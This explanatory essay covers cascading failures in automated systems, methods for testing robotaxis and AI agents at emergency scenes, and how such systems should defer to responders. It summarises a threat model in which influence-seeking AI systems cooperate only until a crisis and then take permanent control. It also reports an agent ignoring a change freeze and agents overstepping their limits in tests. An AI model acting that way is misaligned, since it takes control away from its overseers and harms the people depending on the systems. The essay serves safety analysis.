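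*Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* cites a study of major disturbances reported to the North American reliability body NERC between 1984 and 1988. Relays played some part in 75 per cent of them. This doesn't show that hidden defects caused three-quarters of the disturbances, because "some part" is a broad category. A later review, *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022), reports more specifically that relay failures contributed to more than 70 per cent of major disturbances. It compares these failures to an immune response that does more damage than the disease.

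Systems fail together partly because engineers often prefer a relay that disconnects too readily to one that might miss a real short circuit and let expensive equipment burn. On an ordinary day, a needless disconnection does little harm because other lines can carry the load, but when the system is under stress, it can spread a blackout. *Hidden failures in electric power systems* (Phadke, 2004) describes hidden failures as rare but potentially catastrophic when the system is stressed.

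Robotaxis that stop when in doubt and software that removes servers that may be faulty reflect the same design choice. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a hidden failure is an extreme case of varying difficulty, because the chance of failure is close to zero on normal days and high under stress. Waymo's confirmation requests, for example, became a problem only in a large blackout.

The comparison has limits. A relay's job is narrow enough that engineers can write down what it should do at any given current, but they can't do this for an AI agent that reads logs and decides for itself what to change. An agent could therefore have hidden failures that nobody would think to look for, although it might also notice abnormal conditions, which a simple relay can't.

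### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, described a much larger chain reaction in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines a society that has handed more and more of its work to AI systems. Some of these systems have come to seek influence because doing so also helped them perform well in training. They cooperate with people as long as it helps them gain influence.

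People sensibly fix the small failures they notice, but this may leave no medium-sized accidents to serve as a warning. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if much of that automation failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few systems to malfunction. These failures make conditions stranger for other systems, which fail in turn, while frightened people also make mistakes. The influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate, and people permanently lose control.

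The argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a shock spreads from one automated system to the next, which requires only distribution shift and systems that depend on each other. Such chain reactions have happened in power grids and in Amazon's outage, though on a far smaller scale. The second is that people permanently lose control, which also requires AI systems that pursue influence and turn against people when it suits them. Blackouts and stalled robotaxis are not evidence for this, because nothing suggests that the systems involved were trying to gain anything.

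It also matters whether people can recover. Amazon's engineers could switch off automatic failover, and Waymo's staff could collect the cars that didn't move by themselves. Christiano assumes that people will lose this option as they come to rely on automation for the recovery itself. That seems plausible for some services, such as a data centre that engineers can no longer run without AI agents, but it is a much stronger assumption for a whole society.

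When the essay appeared, Wei Dai replied that AI could cause a catastrophe in so many ways that a single story, even a broad one, might not cover most of the risk. Christiano answered that he saw some of the alternatives as things that would worsen his own scenario. Carl Shulman objected that the essay's wording obscured how much depends on force, since AI systems could keep people from regaining control only if the systems controlled military power. Christiano agreed that this was an important part of the story.

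Society may also get more warning than Christiano feared if accidents like Waymo's failure in the San Francisco blackout keep happening. That failure was medium-sized, people recovered from it within about a day, and it showed the company and its regulators how a whole fleet could get stuck. But a warning helps only if people fix more than its immediate cause, and Waymo's main fix was specific to blackouts.

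## How can these failures be found before an emergency reveals them?

Waymo learned from failures during the San Francisco blackout that burdened ambulances and fire crews. Testing could reveal the same problems with less harm. Analysts can work out some failures on paper and find others in records of past problems. Simulations can reveal failures that nobody thought of. Companies mostly discover overloaded staff and jammed phone lines only by testing their whole organisation.

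### Working backwards from the harm

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a way to find hazards in a design before anyone gets hurt. Older techniques mainly looked for broken parts. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA also looks for unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. This suits emergencies that people are already handling, where a driverless car can stop exactly as its designers intended and still block an ambulance.

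The analysis usually has four steps, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies to the risk of people losing control of AI. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, and write a safety constraint that rules out each hazard. They then draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers, with commands going down and feedback going up. Next they identify how each command could be unsafe, and finally what could cause it to be unsafe.

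Suppose a robotaxi reaches a street that police have closed because of a fire. The losses to prevent are injury to a firefighter and delayed help for a patient. The hazards are a car inside the working area and a car in the path that ambulances need. The controllers are the car's software, the remote assistant and the officer at the junction, who controls the car only if it responds to her gestures. Tandon and colleagues point out that the usual division of driving software into perception, planning and control does not explicitly model human authority. Drawing the officer as a controller exposes that gap because the analyst has to specify how the officer's command reaches the car's planner.

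One of the car's commands is to stop and wait for help, and it can be unsafe in several ways.

| What goes wrong | At the closed street |
|---|---|
| The car doesn't stop | It drives past the fire engine into the working area |
| It stops when it shouldn't | It blocks the only lane that ambulances can use |
| It stops too late | It comes to rest beyond the cones, on top of a hose |
| It stays stopped too long | It sits at the junction while the officer waves it on |

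A self-driving car may stay stopped too long after an officer signals it to move because its cameras can't make out her arm through smoke, or because its software gives the red light priority over her signal. It may recognise the gesture but not be allowed to cross a solid line. Or it may be waiting for a remote assistant who is handling forty other cars. An analyst could cover all these causes by requiring the car to start leaving within ten seconds of a clear signal, even if no assistant answers.

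A test case for a self-driving car might be set at night, with a fire engine stopped across the right-hand lane and its lights flashing. The traffic light is red, an officer waves the car left over a solid line, and the car's remote connection is down for three minutes. An ambulance comes up behind after 30 seconds. The car passes the test if it starts moving within ten seconds, clears a path before the ambulance arrives, and stays at least two metres from anyone on foot. These numbers are illustrative, and a company would have to agree on real ones with the fire service.

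The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with a similar problem, in which a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard requires developers to search for weaknesses and the triggering conditions that expose them, show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system in use. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how developers turn a triggering condition into a test by building a scenario around it and setting criteria for passing.

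The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a test is meant to reveal an unknown, unsafe scenario, which then counts as known and unsafe until engineers have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Heavy smoke seems to have become a known, unsafe scenario for Zoox at a real fire.

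Both methods depend on what the analysts think to ask, and neither shows how often a failure will happen. They are also harder to apply to newer driving software. *UniSTPA* (2025) notes that earlier analyses mostly covered separate modules, whereas some systems now use one network from camera to steering. In such a car, it may be impossible to tell whether the software failed to detect the officer or gave the red light priority.

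### Turning complaints into scenarios

Responders' records include events that an analyst might never imagine, such as a hose filling with water and trapping the car that has just backed over it. But the records are incomplete. San Francisco's dispatchers logged the place and time of a call about a Waymo that was blocking Grant Avenue and holding up a fire crew. The call alone doesn't show whether the car was waiting for an assistant or had lost its connection. A scenario built from the log should keep the known facts and vary the unknown ones, because a single guess would test only one version of the incident. The company's recordings could fill many of the gaps.

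Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, turned the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA into simulated tests. They started with 2,295 crashes, dropped those with redacted descriptions, which left 1,911, and then kept only the 235 with simple movements that their simulator could easily reproduce. Nine of these were in work zones. The researchers sorted the 235 into 20 groups and had a language model write a scenario for each.

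They then ran a simple driving program through the 20 scenarios. At the first attempt it collided in four, all of which contained a work zone, though the language model had added one of those work zones by mistake. The program often hit cones, which it reacted to less than to vehicles. The researchers found this weakness because they had given rare kinds of crash their own groups. If they had picked 20 crashes at random, they would have expected less than one work zone and might well have missed the problem.

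However, the filtering removed crashes in which a vehicle was reversing, so it would have excluded the Austin hose incident even if someone had reported it as a crash. Blocked ambulances are mostly missing from these reports even before filtering. Where a report had no useful detail, the language model made up a plausible crash, which may be a good test but doesn't record a real event.

Near misses are another source of test cases. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, a tool that finds moments in failure-free simulations when the car came close to failing, then changes the situation slightly and runs it again. Many of these near misses became failures. A robotaxi company could start from recordings of cars that hesitated in front of a fire engine for ten seconds and then moved, and rerun the scene with, for instance, the remote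 assistant responding a minute later. For AI agents, a company could use its reviews of past outages, especially if they list which changes engineers made and when.

### Changing several conditions at once

A self-driving car can pass every test of a single difficulty and still fail when two occur together. Suppose a car can't make out an officer's gesture through smoke but passes the smoke test by contacting a remote assistant, who answers in 20 seconds. It also passes a test with no connection, because it recognises the gesture in clear air and doesn't need help. At a smoky scene with no connection, it can neither make out the gesture nor reach the assistant, so it stays where it is.

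In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how often this happens with questions about photographs rather than with driving. For each of 1,500 questions, they degraded the picture, the wording or both, which gave 40 tests with one change and 400 with two. Two of the four AI models failed at least one two-change test on between 26 and 29 per cent of the questions for which they had passed all 40 one-change tests.

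Even among questions that also passed the most severe combinations, 11 to 14 per cent failed under a milder one. In one example, slight blur and a few garbled letters together changed a model's answer from black to brown, though the model had passed every combination at full strength. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests failed, so an average score would have looked excellent. These percentages won't carry over to cars, but cars can also pass the most severe tests and fail a milder combination.

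The number of tests needed to cover every combination of conditions grows quickly. If lights, smoke, gestures, blocked exits and lost communications each have three settings, there are 243 combinations. Changing one condition at a time takes 11 tests, but a different choice of 11 tests can cover far more interactions by including every pair of settings at least once. *WM-Cov* (2026) uses pairs to measure how thoroughly a set of simulated drives tests a car, because failures often come from context and behaviour together. Those 11 tests could still easily miss the case of the stuck car in the smoke, which needs three conditions at once (smoke, a gesture and no connection).

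Wan and Wang found that it was better to start with the combinations that had made other models fail. With 25 extra tests per question, this method found about 80 per cent of the vulnerable questions, compared with 65 to 68 per cent for starting with the most severe combinations and 53 to 57 per cent for covering pairs. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model would predict this result. Robotaxi companies could therefore find their own failures faster if they shared the scenes in which their cars had failed.

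### Simulations that search for failures

Most random simulations of a good driving system end safely and reveal little about how it fails. A search uses the result of each run to choose a more dangerous scenario for the next.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the researchers added errors to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle was. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. The team then used adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program looks for errors that cause a collision and earns a higher reward for more likely ones. This method produced collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs.

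The program was trying to cause crashes, so that figure is not a crash rate. The program also tended to keep finding the same kind of failure. A second method kept the most dangerous 30 per cent of the error patterns, trained a generator on them and repeated the process. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and involved errors that were more likely to occur. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The researchers blamed the planning software for the other five.

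The failures a search finds depend on how it scores each run. Warner and colleagues scored runs by how close the truck came to another vehicle. That makes sense for finding collisions, but it would never lead the search to a car parked safely in front of an ambulance. For emergencies that people are already handling, the score could be how many seconds an ambulance has to wait. The search could then vary the smoke, the officer's position and the delay in remote help.

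A search for these failures would also need realistic scenes. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator that generates both camera images and laser-sensor data and lets engineers change a scene with a written prompt. Its examples include a drive out of a raging fire, a flooded cul-de-sac and a broken-down truck blocking the road. Waymo gave no figures on how well the car's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on real streets. A company with such a simulator also has to test the right scenes and fix the failures it finds. Two months after the announcement, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio.

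*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares its simulator, which generates scenes, with an older one that reconstructs them from recordings. The developers ran four driving programs through 501 scenes in each, and both simulators ranked the programs in the same order by how often they crashed or left the road. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because three of the four were the same program with four, two or one cameras. The developers also counted incidents only while the car was within four metres of the path in the original recording. The right response to a closed street is often to leave the usual path, so the comparison is weakest for the driving that matters most at managed scenes.

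### Finding what the errors have in common

A developer who runs a large set of tests may find thousands of errors and not know what links them. Feldman and colleagues found one such link, flashing emergency lights at night, because they already suspected it. Developers without a particular suspicion can use other methods to search for groups of inputs with high error rates.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to propose descriptions of objects that a detector might miss, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. The language model drew on both general knowledge and captions of the images. A second model scored how well each object fitted each description. The method kept a description only if the detector made more errors on objects that fitted it better, which helps to remove descriptions of weaknesses that the detector doesn't have.

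To test the method, the researchers built a collection of more than 12,000 images with 42 groups of errors that experts had defined. Annotators spent 1,500 hours on it. On object detection, the method's ten highest-ranked results had a precision of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods. More than a quarter of these results were therefore wrong, so a person still has to check them.

A developer could use a similar method to check whether a car makes more errors when a person in uniform faces it with a raised arm. For an AI agent, the developer might check whether failures cluster in the ten minutes after an engineer has changed something. But no method can find a group of cases that the data don't contain, and ordinary driving footage includes few fires.

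### Do simulated responders behave like real ones?

*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated seven kinds of encounter with emergency vehicles, such as an ambulance crossing a red light or passing between two queues of cars. Object detectors did worst when other traffic was moving aside, with an average precision of about 0.42, compared with 0.62 when the emergency vehicle ran a red light. Seven trained programs predicted where vehicles would be over the next five seconds. On average, none was more accurate than assuming that every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction.

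The researchers also asked five models that process images and text to classify 105 videos as normal, near miss or collision. The most accurate model classified about 70 per cent correctly, but its scores show that it labelled every video normal, including all the near misses and collisions.

These results show that emergency traffic is hard for software, but the simulation is very different from a managed scene. The other drivers follow programmed rules for making way, the simulation uses only one map, and the tests of detection and prediction used a single recording of each kind of encounter. The cameras are on the emergency vehicle, not on the car that has to respond to it. None of the seven encounters includes an officer directing traffic.

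The best evidence on simulated people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same parts. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real customers, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The models were too cooperative, giving all their information at the start and seldom objecting when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

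*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They also exposed different failures than real customers did.

Simulated officers may well be too cooperative in the same way. A programmed officer can face the car and repeat a clear signal until it moves, but the deputy in Dallas told the car to go forward, then reached in and took hold of the wheel. There seems to be no published comparison of simulated and real responders. A company could make one by running the same scenes in simulation and on a training ground with real firefighters, then checking whether the car fails in the same scenes and about as often.

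### What passing the tests proves

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. We can find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record by setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p*. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is about 3/*n* when *p* is small.

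If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent. A system that fails on average once in a hundred trials would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty. The upper bound is 10 per cent after 30 trials without a failure and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

Evidence about rare events is slow to collect. The invented fleet that met 1,000 managed scenes a year would need a whole year without a failure to support a claim that it fails in fewer than 0.3 per cent of them. For driving in general, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an estimate that a statistical demonstration of safety would take more than 11 billion miles, and notes that random routes cover rare road layouts poorly. Staging emergency scenes is much faster than waiting for them,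 but the bound then applies only to the mix of scenes the company staged.

The rule fails if the trials aren't independent or representative. Three hundred runs at one junction with slightly different smoke provide much less evidence than 300 separate scenes. If only 30 of the 300 scenes involve smoke, those 30 can only show that the failure rate in smoke is below 10 per cent. The 2,000 clean random runs in the truck study support a collision rate below 0.15 per cent for that manoeuvre and that model of sensor error, but collisions were still possible, and the searches later found them.

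If developers keep changing the software until it passes the same 300 scenes, the clean record partly reflects their work on those scenes, and they need new scenes to estimate the failure rate. Any large software update raises the same problem.

### Drills and deliberate faults

Testing a single car would not have revealed the backlog that stopped Waymo's fleet. To rehearse a blackout, a company could replay old requests to its remote assistants at two, five and ten times the normal rate, with no real cars depending on the answers. The rate has to exceed what the assistants can handle. The company should measure the longest waits as well as the average, and check whether the assistants deal first with cars blocking ambulances.

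Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency planning that also covers lost communications, overwhelmed recovery crews and the many people who may depend on driverless cars to evacuate. They want local officials involved because those officials are often among the best informed and least powerful people in the field.

A joint exercise could test the hotline as well. Dispatchers could call it 30 times in an afternoon about cars in real locations, without warning the staff who answer. A fire crew on a training ground could close a street around several cars while the company cuts the connection to half of them. The crew should do whatever they would do on a real call, since following a script would again make them too cooperative. It would be fair for the companies to pay for these exercises, which take crews away from other work. Smith argues that responders in San Francisco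 and Austin are already in effect subsidising the industry.

Software engineers have a well-established version of such drills, called chaos engineering, in which they deliberately break part of a service and check whether the rest keeps working. It grew out of a set of tools at Netflix, and *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) lists Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that have adopted it. The size of the fault matters, because Amazon's lease managers might well have passed a test in which only a few hundred servers lost their leases.

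Researchers have begun to test AI agents by deliberately making their tools fail. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) imitates the failures of live systems. Of the six earlier tests it lists for comparison, only one injected faults, and only partly. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on incidents from 1,774 public software projects that connect agents to tools. Some of the faults are permanent, while others are temporary or come and go. The paper's main finding is that larger models are not reliably better at coping with them. It recommends using its method to stress-test agents but not to certify them, because public projects don't report all kinds of fault equally. Neither paper tests how agents behave while someone else is repairing the tools.

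### A test with engineers in it

Published tests of agents in outages have mostly had the agent work alone. To find out whether an agent would disrupt a repair, testers need to put it in a broken system that people are already changing.

Testers could use a copy of an online shop with realistic traffic and introduce a fault, such as a release that corrupts records. Two engineers start the repair and switch off some of the servers on purpose. Other servers have crashed and are safe to restart. After ten minutes, someone who isn't working on the incident asks an AI agent to fix the slow service. In a third of the runs the engineers have noted their changes in the incident record, in a third only in a chat channel, and in a third nowhere. The testers also run the same faults with the engineers working without the agent.

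The most important score measures how well the agent tells damage from deliberate changes. If it restarts a share *a* of the crashed servers and, without permission, a share *b* of those the engineers switched off, its score is *a* − *b*. A perfect agent scores 1, and an agent that restarts everything or nothing scores 0. Comparing the score across the three kinds of record would show how much it helps the agent to have access to the engineers' notes.

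The next score is the harm to users when the agent is present, divided by the harm when the engineers work alone. A score above 1 means the agent made the outage worse. Tian and colleagues used a similar ratio but compared their agents with doing nothing, which is an easier standard to beat. The testers should also count the minutes that engineers spend answering the agent, checking its claims and reversing its changes, along with any false statements that an engineer acts on. They should report these figures separately, because a combined score could look good after a quick repair even if the agent had switched a dangerous server back on.

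The test would be expensive. To support the claim that an agent undoes a deliberate change in fewer than 1 per cent of outages, testers would need 300 suitable runs in which it never does so. If each run takes two engineers an hour, that is 600 hours of skilled work. Scripts that replay engineers' changes from past outages could handle most of the runs, but they can't be confused by the agent's actions, as an engineer might be. The testers would need some runs with real engineers to check that the scripts give similar results.

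### What testing can't find

These methods will still miss some failures, because responders improvise and because two companies' cars may block each other in a way that neither company could have tested alone. The failures found so far can suggest how much is missing. Under a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If testers have found 40 failures and eight were one of a kind, the chance is about one in five. This assumes that future emergencies will resemble the tests, so the true chance is probably higher.

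Staged deployment limits the harm these failures can do. When Zoox's software failed to recognise heavy smoke, the company had only 105 affected cars to fix. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out a staged approach for automated vehicles that need an exemption from federal safety standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. The agency first grants permission that fits what the system can already do, and can widen it later. The notice doesn't make wider permission depend on how the vehicles perform at managed scenes, though that would be a natural condition to add.

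Companies also have to keep looking for failures after they deploy their systems. A global regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026 with American support, includes provisions for monitoring vehicles in use. NHTSA reports that its inquiries into reported crashes contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls in about a year. Incidents in which vehicles obstruct emergency responders would need to be reported separately from crashes.

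Some problems appear only in a large fleet. Fifty cars will rarely overload forty remote assistants, so a company could run them for years without learning how the queue behaves with 800 cars. It would have to repeat the overload drill at the new size before adding the cars. A company using an AI agent to manage servers can first let it only suggest changes, then let it restart one or two servers an hour in a single service. If the agent misreads a repair, engineers may notice before it has switched everything back on.

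## What should an AI system do when people are already in charge?

Testing an AI system at a managed scene requires first deciding what it should do there. The usual answer, that it should defer to the people present, is right most of the time, but it doesn't specify whom to obey, what to do before anyone has given an instruction, or what to do if the instruction is wrong. In 2002, obeying the person in charge contributed to a collision between two aircraft over southern Germany that killed 71 people.

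### An order of conduct

The same order of steps would suit a robotaxi and a software agent.

1. Notice signs that people are responding, such as cones, a hose or an open incident record.
2. Find out who is directing the response.
3. Start nothing that would be hard to undo. This applies from the first sign, while the system is still working out who is in charge.
4. Show responders what it is doing, what it will do next and what it can't do.
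5. Follow valid instructions from the person in charge or someone acting for her.
6. Leave, wait or help, as she asks. If she asks for nothing, leave if the way out is clear, and otherwise wait where it is least in the way.

Helping comes last, and only on request, because an uninvited helper is "freelancing" in Google's sense, however good the idea.

Much of this follows from an essay by Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. Klein and colleagues started with what people need from each other to work together. Team members have to intend to cooperate, which they call a Basic Compact. They also have to be able to predict and direct one another, and they need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions that they keep up to date.

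Predictability matters because people can plan their own actions only if they know roughly what the others will do. Klein and colleagues noticed that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable. A fire crew can work around a car that always pulls over to the kerb and waits, but may find it harder to work with one that finds a new solution at every fire, even if each solution is good.

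A directable system is one whose behaviour people can change as priorities shift. The essay recommends policies, which are explicit limits that people can alter while the system runs and that don't depend on its cooperation. The change freeze that Replit's agent ignored was only an instruction, whereas such a policy would have removed the agent's permission to write to the live database.

Being open about intentions includes reporting trouble early. On an aircraft, automation can compensate for ice on a wing without the crew noticing, until it nears its limit and the pilots have to take over unprepared. A robotaxi should alert remote staff when it first becomes uncertain about a street, rather than after it has stopped in the middle of the road. Anyone who intends to leave the joint work also has to warn the others. An agent breaks this rule if it reaches its time limit halfway through a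 repair and stops without telling anyone.

But every message takes up somebody's time, and the essay also makes it a requirement to keep that time down. Alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late. A system should usually display its state where responders can look when they want to, and interrupt them only when it needs a decision.

These principles come from experience, not experiments. In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought no foreseeable machine could take a full part in such teamwork. Language models have since become much better at reading and answering messages, which is part of that teamwork. The principles have lasted, and Nash presented all ten to software engineers in 2024. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had offered a shorter test: people should be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and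 to redirect it easily.

### What each choice costs if the system is wrong

An AI system that reaches an emergency and detects signs that people are already managing it can continue, stop, withdraw or hand over to a person. Its assessment may be wrong, and the harm from each choice depends on whether people really are in charge.

| Choice | Harm if people are in charge | Harm if nobody is |
|---|---|---|
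| Continue | It may injure someone or undo the response | None beyond the ordinary risks |
| Stop | It may block the way in, or leave a change half made | It delays traffic or a needed repair |
| Withdraw | It may cross a hose, or reverse a change that responders now rely on | It takes a detour or leaves a fault unrepaired |
| Hand over | It takes up a busy person's time | It takes up someone's time for nothing |

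The best choice for a car depends on its distance from the emergency. From a hundred metres away, it can turn into a side street to keep out of a fire engine's way, and it loses only a few minutes if the flashing lights turn out to belong to a tow truck. Once the car is among the hoses, turning round may be the most disruptive thing it can do. A car should therefore withdraw on weak evidence while it is far away, but once it is close, it should need much better evidence that its path is clear.

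Stopping is usually safer for a software agent than for a car, because an idle agent doesn't block a street. The exception is an agent that is halfway through a change, such as moving records from one database to another. Withdrawing can also be risky if the agent reverses its earlier changes, because this alters the system again during the incident, and engineers may have based their diagnosis on the state it was in before the reversal.

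An agent can decide whether to ask before acting by comparing the expected harm of each choice. Suppose it finds that a server is off. If the server has crashed, waiting five minutes for an answer does one unit of harm. If an engineer switched it off on purpose, restarting it does 100 units. Let *q* be the chance that someone switched it off on purpose. Restarting without asking does less harm on average only if 100*q* is less than 1 − *q*, or *q* is below about 1 per cent. If answering the question also does one unit of harm to the responders, the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. The chance may well be that low on a quiet day, but it is far higher when an incident is open and half the servers are off, so the agent should ask then.

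A handover works only if someone accepts it. Until a remote assistant or an engineer confirms that they have taken control, the system is still responsible for what it is doing and needs a safe way to wait.

### A robotaxi, a fire hose and a waving officer

Imagine an empty robotaxi driving to collect a passenger at night. It turns a corner and detects flashing lights about 80 metres ahead. A hose runs across the street in front of a fire engine, and a police officer is waving an arm at the junction between the robotaxi and the fire engine.

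The hose and the lights are enough to show that people are responding. The car slows down, drops its planned route along the street and contacts remote assistance straight away, so that someone is already watching if it needs help later. It would take a side street before the junction, but there isn't one, so it approaches at walking pace and keeps to the side to leave room for an ambulance.

The officer is the nearest person directing traffic, so the car treats her as the person in charge. Her wave could mean that the car should come forward, turn left or go back. The car picks the most likely meaning that doesn't take it across the hose, which is to turn left. It indicates left before it moves, so that she has time to correct it. It turns if she keeps waving and stops if she raises her palm.

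Suppose instead that she clearly waves the car straight on, over the hose. She may not have noticed the hose, or she may know that it is empty. Driving over a hose that is supplying firefighters inside a building could cut off their water, and backing up would not undo the harm. The car should stop short of the hose and announce over its loudspeaker that a hose is in the way and that the car can turn left or reverse. If she confirms that the car should cross, it should move aside while a remote assistant who can see the hose decides whether crossing is safe.

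The remote assistant should not overrule the officer on where traffic goes, because he sees the street through the car's cameras, while she can see what is coming from every direction and may have heard on her radio that an ambulance is a minute away. He should help the car carry out her instruction or explain to her why it can't.

If the car has misread the scene, the mistake does little harm. The person waving might be a pedestrian hailing a taxi next to a burst water main. In that case, the car has made an unnecessary left turn, and its passenger waits a few minutes longer.

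### An agent and an edit it doesn't understand

At 2:30 one afternoon, a sales manager asks an AI agent to find out why an online shop's payments are slow and fix the problem. The agent finds an open incident and a freeze on changes to the payment system. It also finds that at 2:10 an engineer lowered the payment service's limit on database connections from 200 to 20 without leaving an explanation.

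The edit looks like the cause because payments are queuing for the 20 connections it allows. Restoring the old limit would probably clear the queue within a minute. But the engineer may have lowered the limit because payments were corrupting records and she wanted to slow the damage while a colleague worked on a repair.

The agent should start by reading the incident record, the responders' chat channel and the log of recent changes to find out who the incident commander is, what the responders think is wrong, and what they have changed since the trouble began. It should read the freeze notice for its scope, end time and any exceptions. It should also check its own work, including scheduled tasks and any other agents it has started, because one of them may be about to change the same system. Even reading can add load, so it should use copies and existing logs where it can, and not run heavy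 queries on a struggling database.

The AI system should leave the connection limit alone, along with anything else that responders have changed since the incident began and anything the freeze covers. That includes apparent clutter such as old log files and stopped servers, because engineers may need them as evidence. The system can cancel its own tasks that have not started. If a task is already running, the system should tell the commander what would happen if it stopped the task or let it finish, and let her choose.

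If the record explains the edit, the agent doesn't need to ask about it. If it doesn't, the agent should send one short question to the commander, not to the sales manager, who has no authority over the incident. The question could be "Is the limit of 20 database connections deliberate? I will leave it unless you tell me otherwise." A busy commander can answer that with one word or safely ignore it. The agent should interrupt more forcefully only for a danger she may not know about, such as a database disk that will be full in 12 minutes.

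The agent should briefly tell the sales manager that engineers are handling the problem, that a freeze is in force, and that the agent has changed nothing. It should give the commander more detail by adding to the incident record what it read and when, any changes it made before it noticed the incident, and which of its tasks are still running. It should separate what it has observed (payments are queuing for connections) from what it infers (the limit is causing the queue). If the commander then asks it to do something, it should record each action before taking it, in case it runs out of turns before it can report.

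For example, the commander might ask the agent to watch the queue and warn her if it passes 5,000 payments. The agent would then be useful without changing anything.

### What AI companies tell their models

Some of the rules that AI companies publish for their models fit emergencies that people are already handling well. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires a model that takes actions to stay within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope covers which goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The model may not go beyond the scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

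An incident commander could use this arrangement directly. She might let an agent read any log and restart two named servers until three o'clock, when the permission would expire even if she had forgotten about it.

OpenAI also wants its models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption, including for people who aren't users. Before an irreversible step, the model should prepare in case someone shuts it down partway through, for instance by making a backup or writing down how to undo what it has done. It must not try to evade shutdown, and any agents it delegates work to must also respect requests to stop. OpenAI warns that too many requests for confirmation could teach users to say yes automatically, like the engineer who approves everything.

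The rules are less well suited to deciding whom to obey. OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command. Its own fixed rules come first, then instructions it sends to the model, then those of the developer who built the product, then those of the user. Text that the model finds through its tools has no authority unless someone higher in the chain grants it. In the payment example, the sales manager is the user, while the commander's note in the incident record is text the agent found, so by default the sales manager's instructions take priority over hers.

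A careful model could still reach the right answer, because it is supposed to consider what other people plausibly want and to avoid harmful side effects. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company also clarified in October 2025 that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority if this matches what the user wants. But it would be safer not to rely on the model's judgement. The company running the agent can write a developer instruction that gives the incident commander's notes priority over users' requests while an incident is open.

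OpenAI last updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026, and its summary of that update lists no change to the rules on scope or side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the chain of command also covers incomplete instructions, where an agent has to fill in details itself while controlling its effects on the world. Most requests during an outage are incomplete in this way.

Anthropic relies more on general values. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and priorities that it wants its Claude models to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, who wrote most of it, put being "broadly safe" first, which means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. Anthropic wants Claude to respect this oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning. That would cover an engineer with the authority to switch an agent off, but it less clearly covers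 a firefighter who wants a car moved, since she is managing a fire and not overseeing AI.

Published rules describe how a company intends its models to behave, which can differ from how they actually behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect its rules. In the outage tests by Fu and colleagues, and in another team's tests with vague instructions, agents overstepped their limits often enough to suggest a large gap between intended and actual behavior.

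Neither experiment had a responder tell the agent to stop. Testers could easily add this by having an engineer order a halt while the agent is restarting the third of ten servers, then counting how many more it restarts. They should try the order both as a direct message and as a note in the incident record, because the two carry very different authority under the chain of command.

### When the person in charge is wrong

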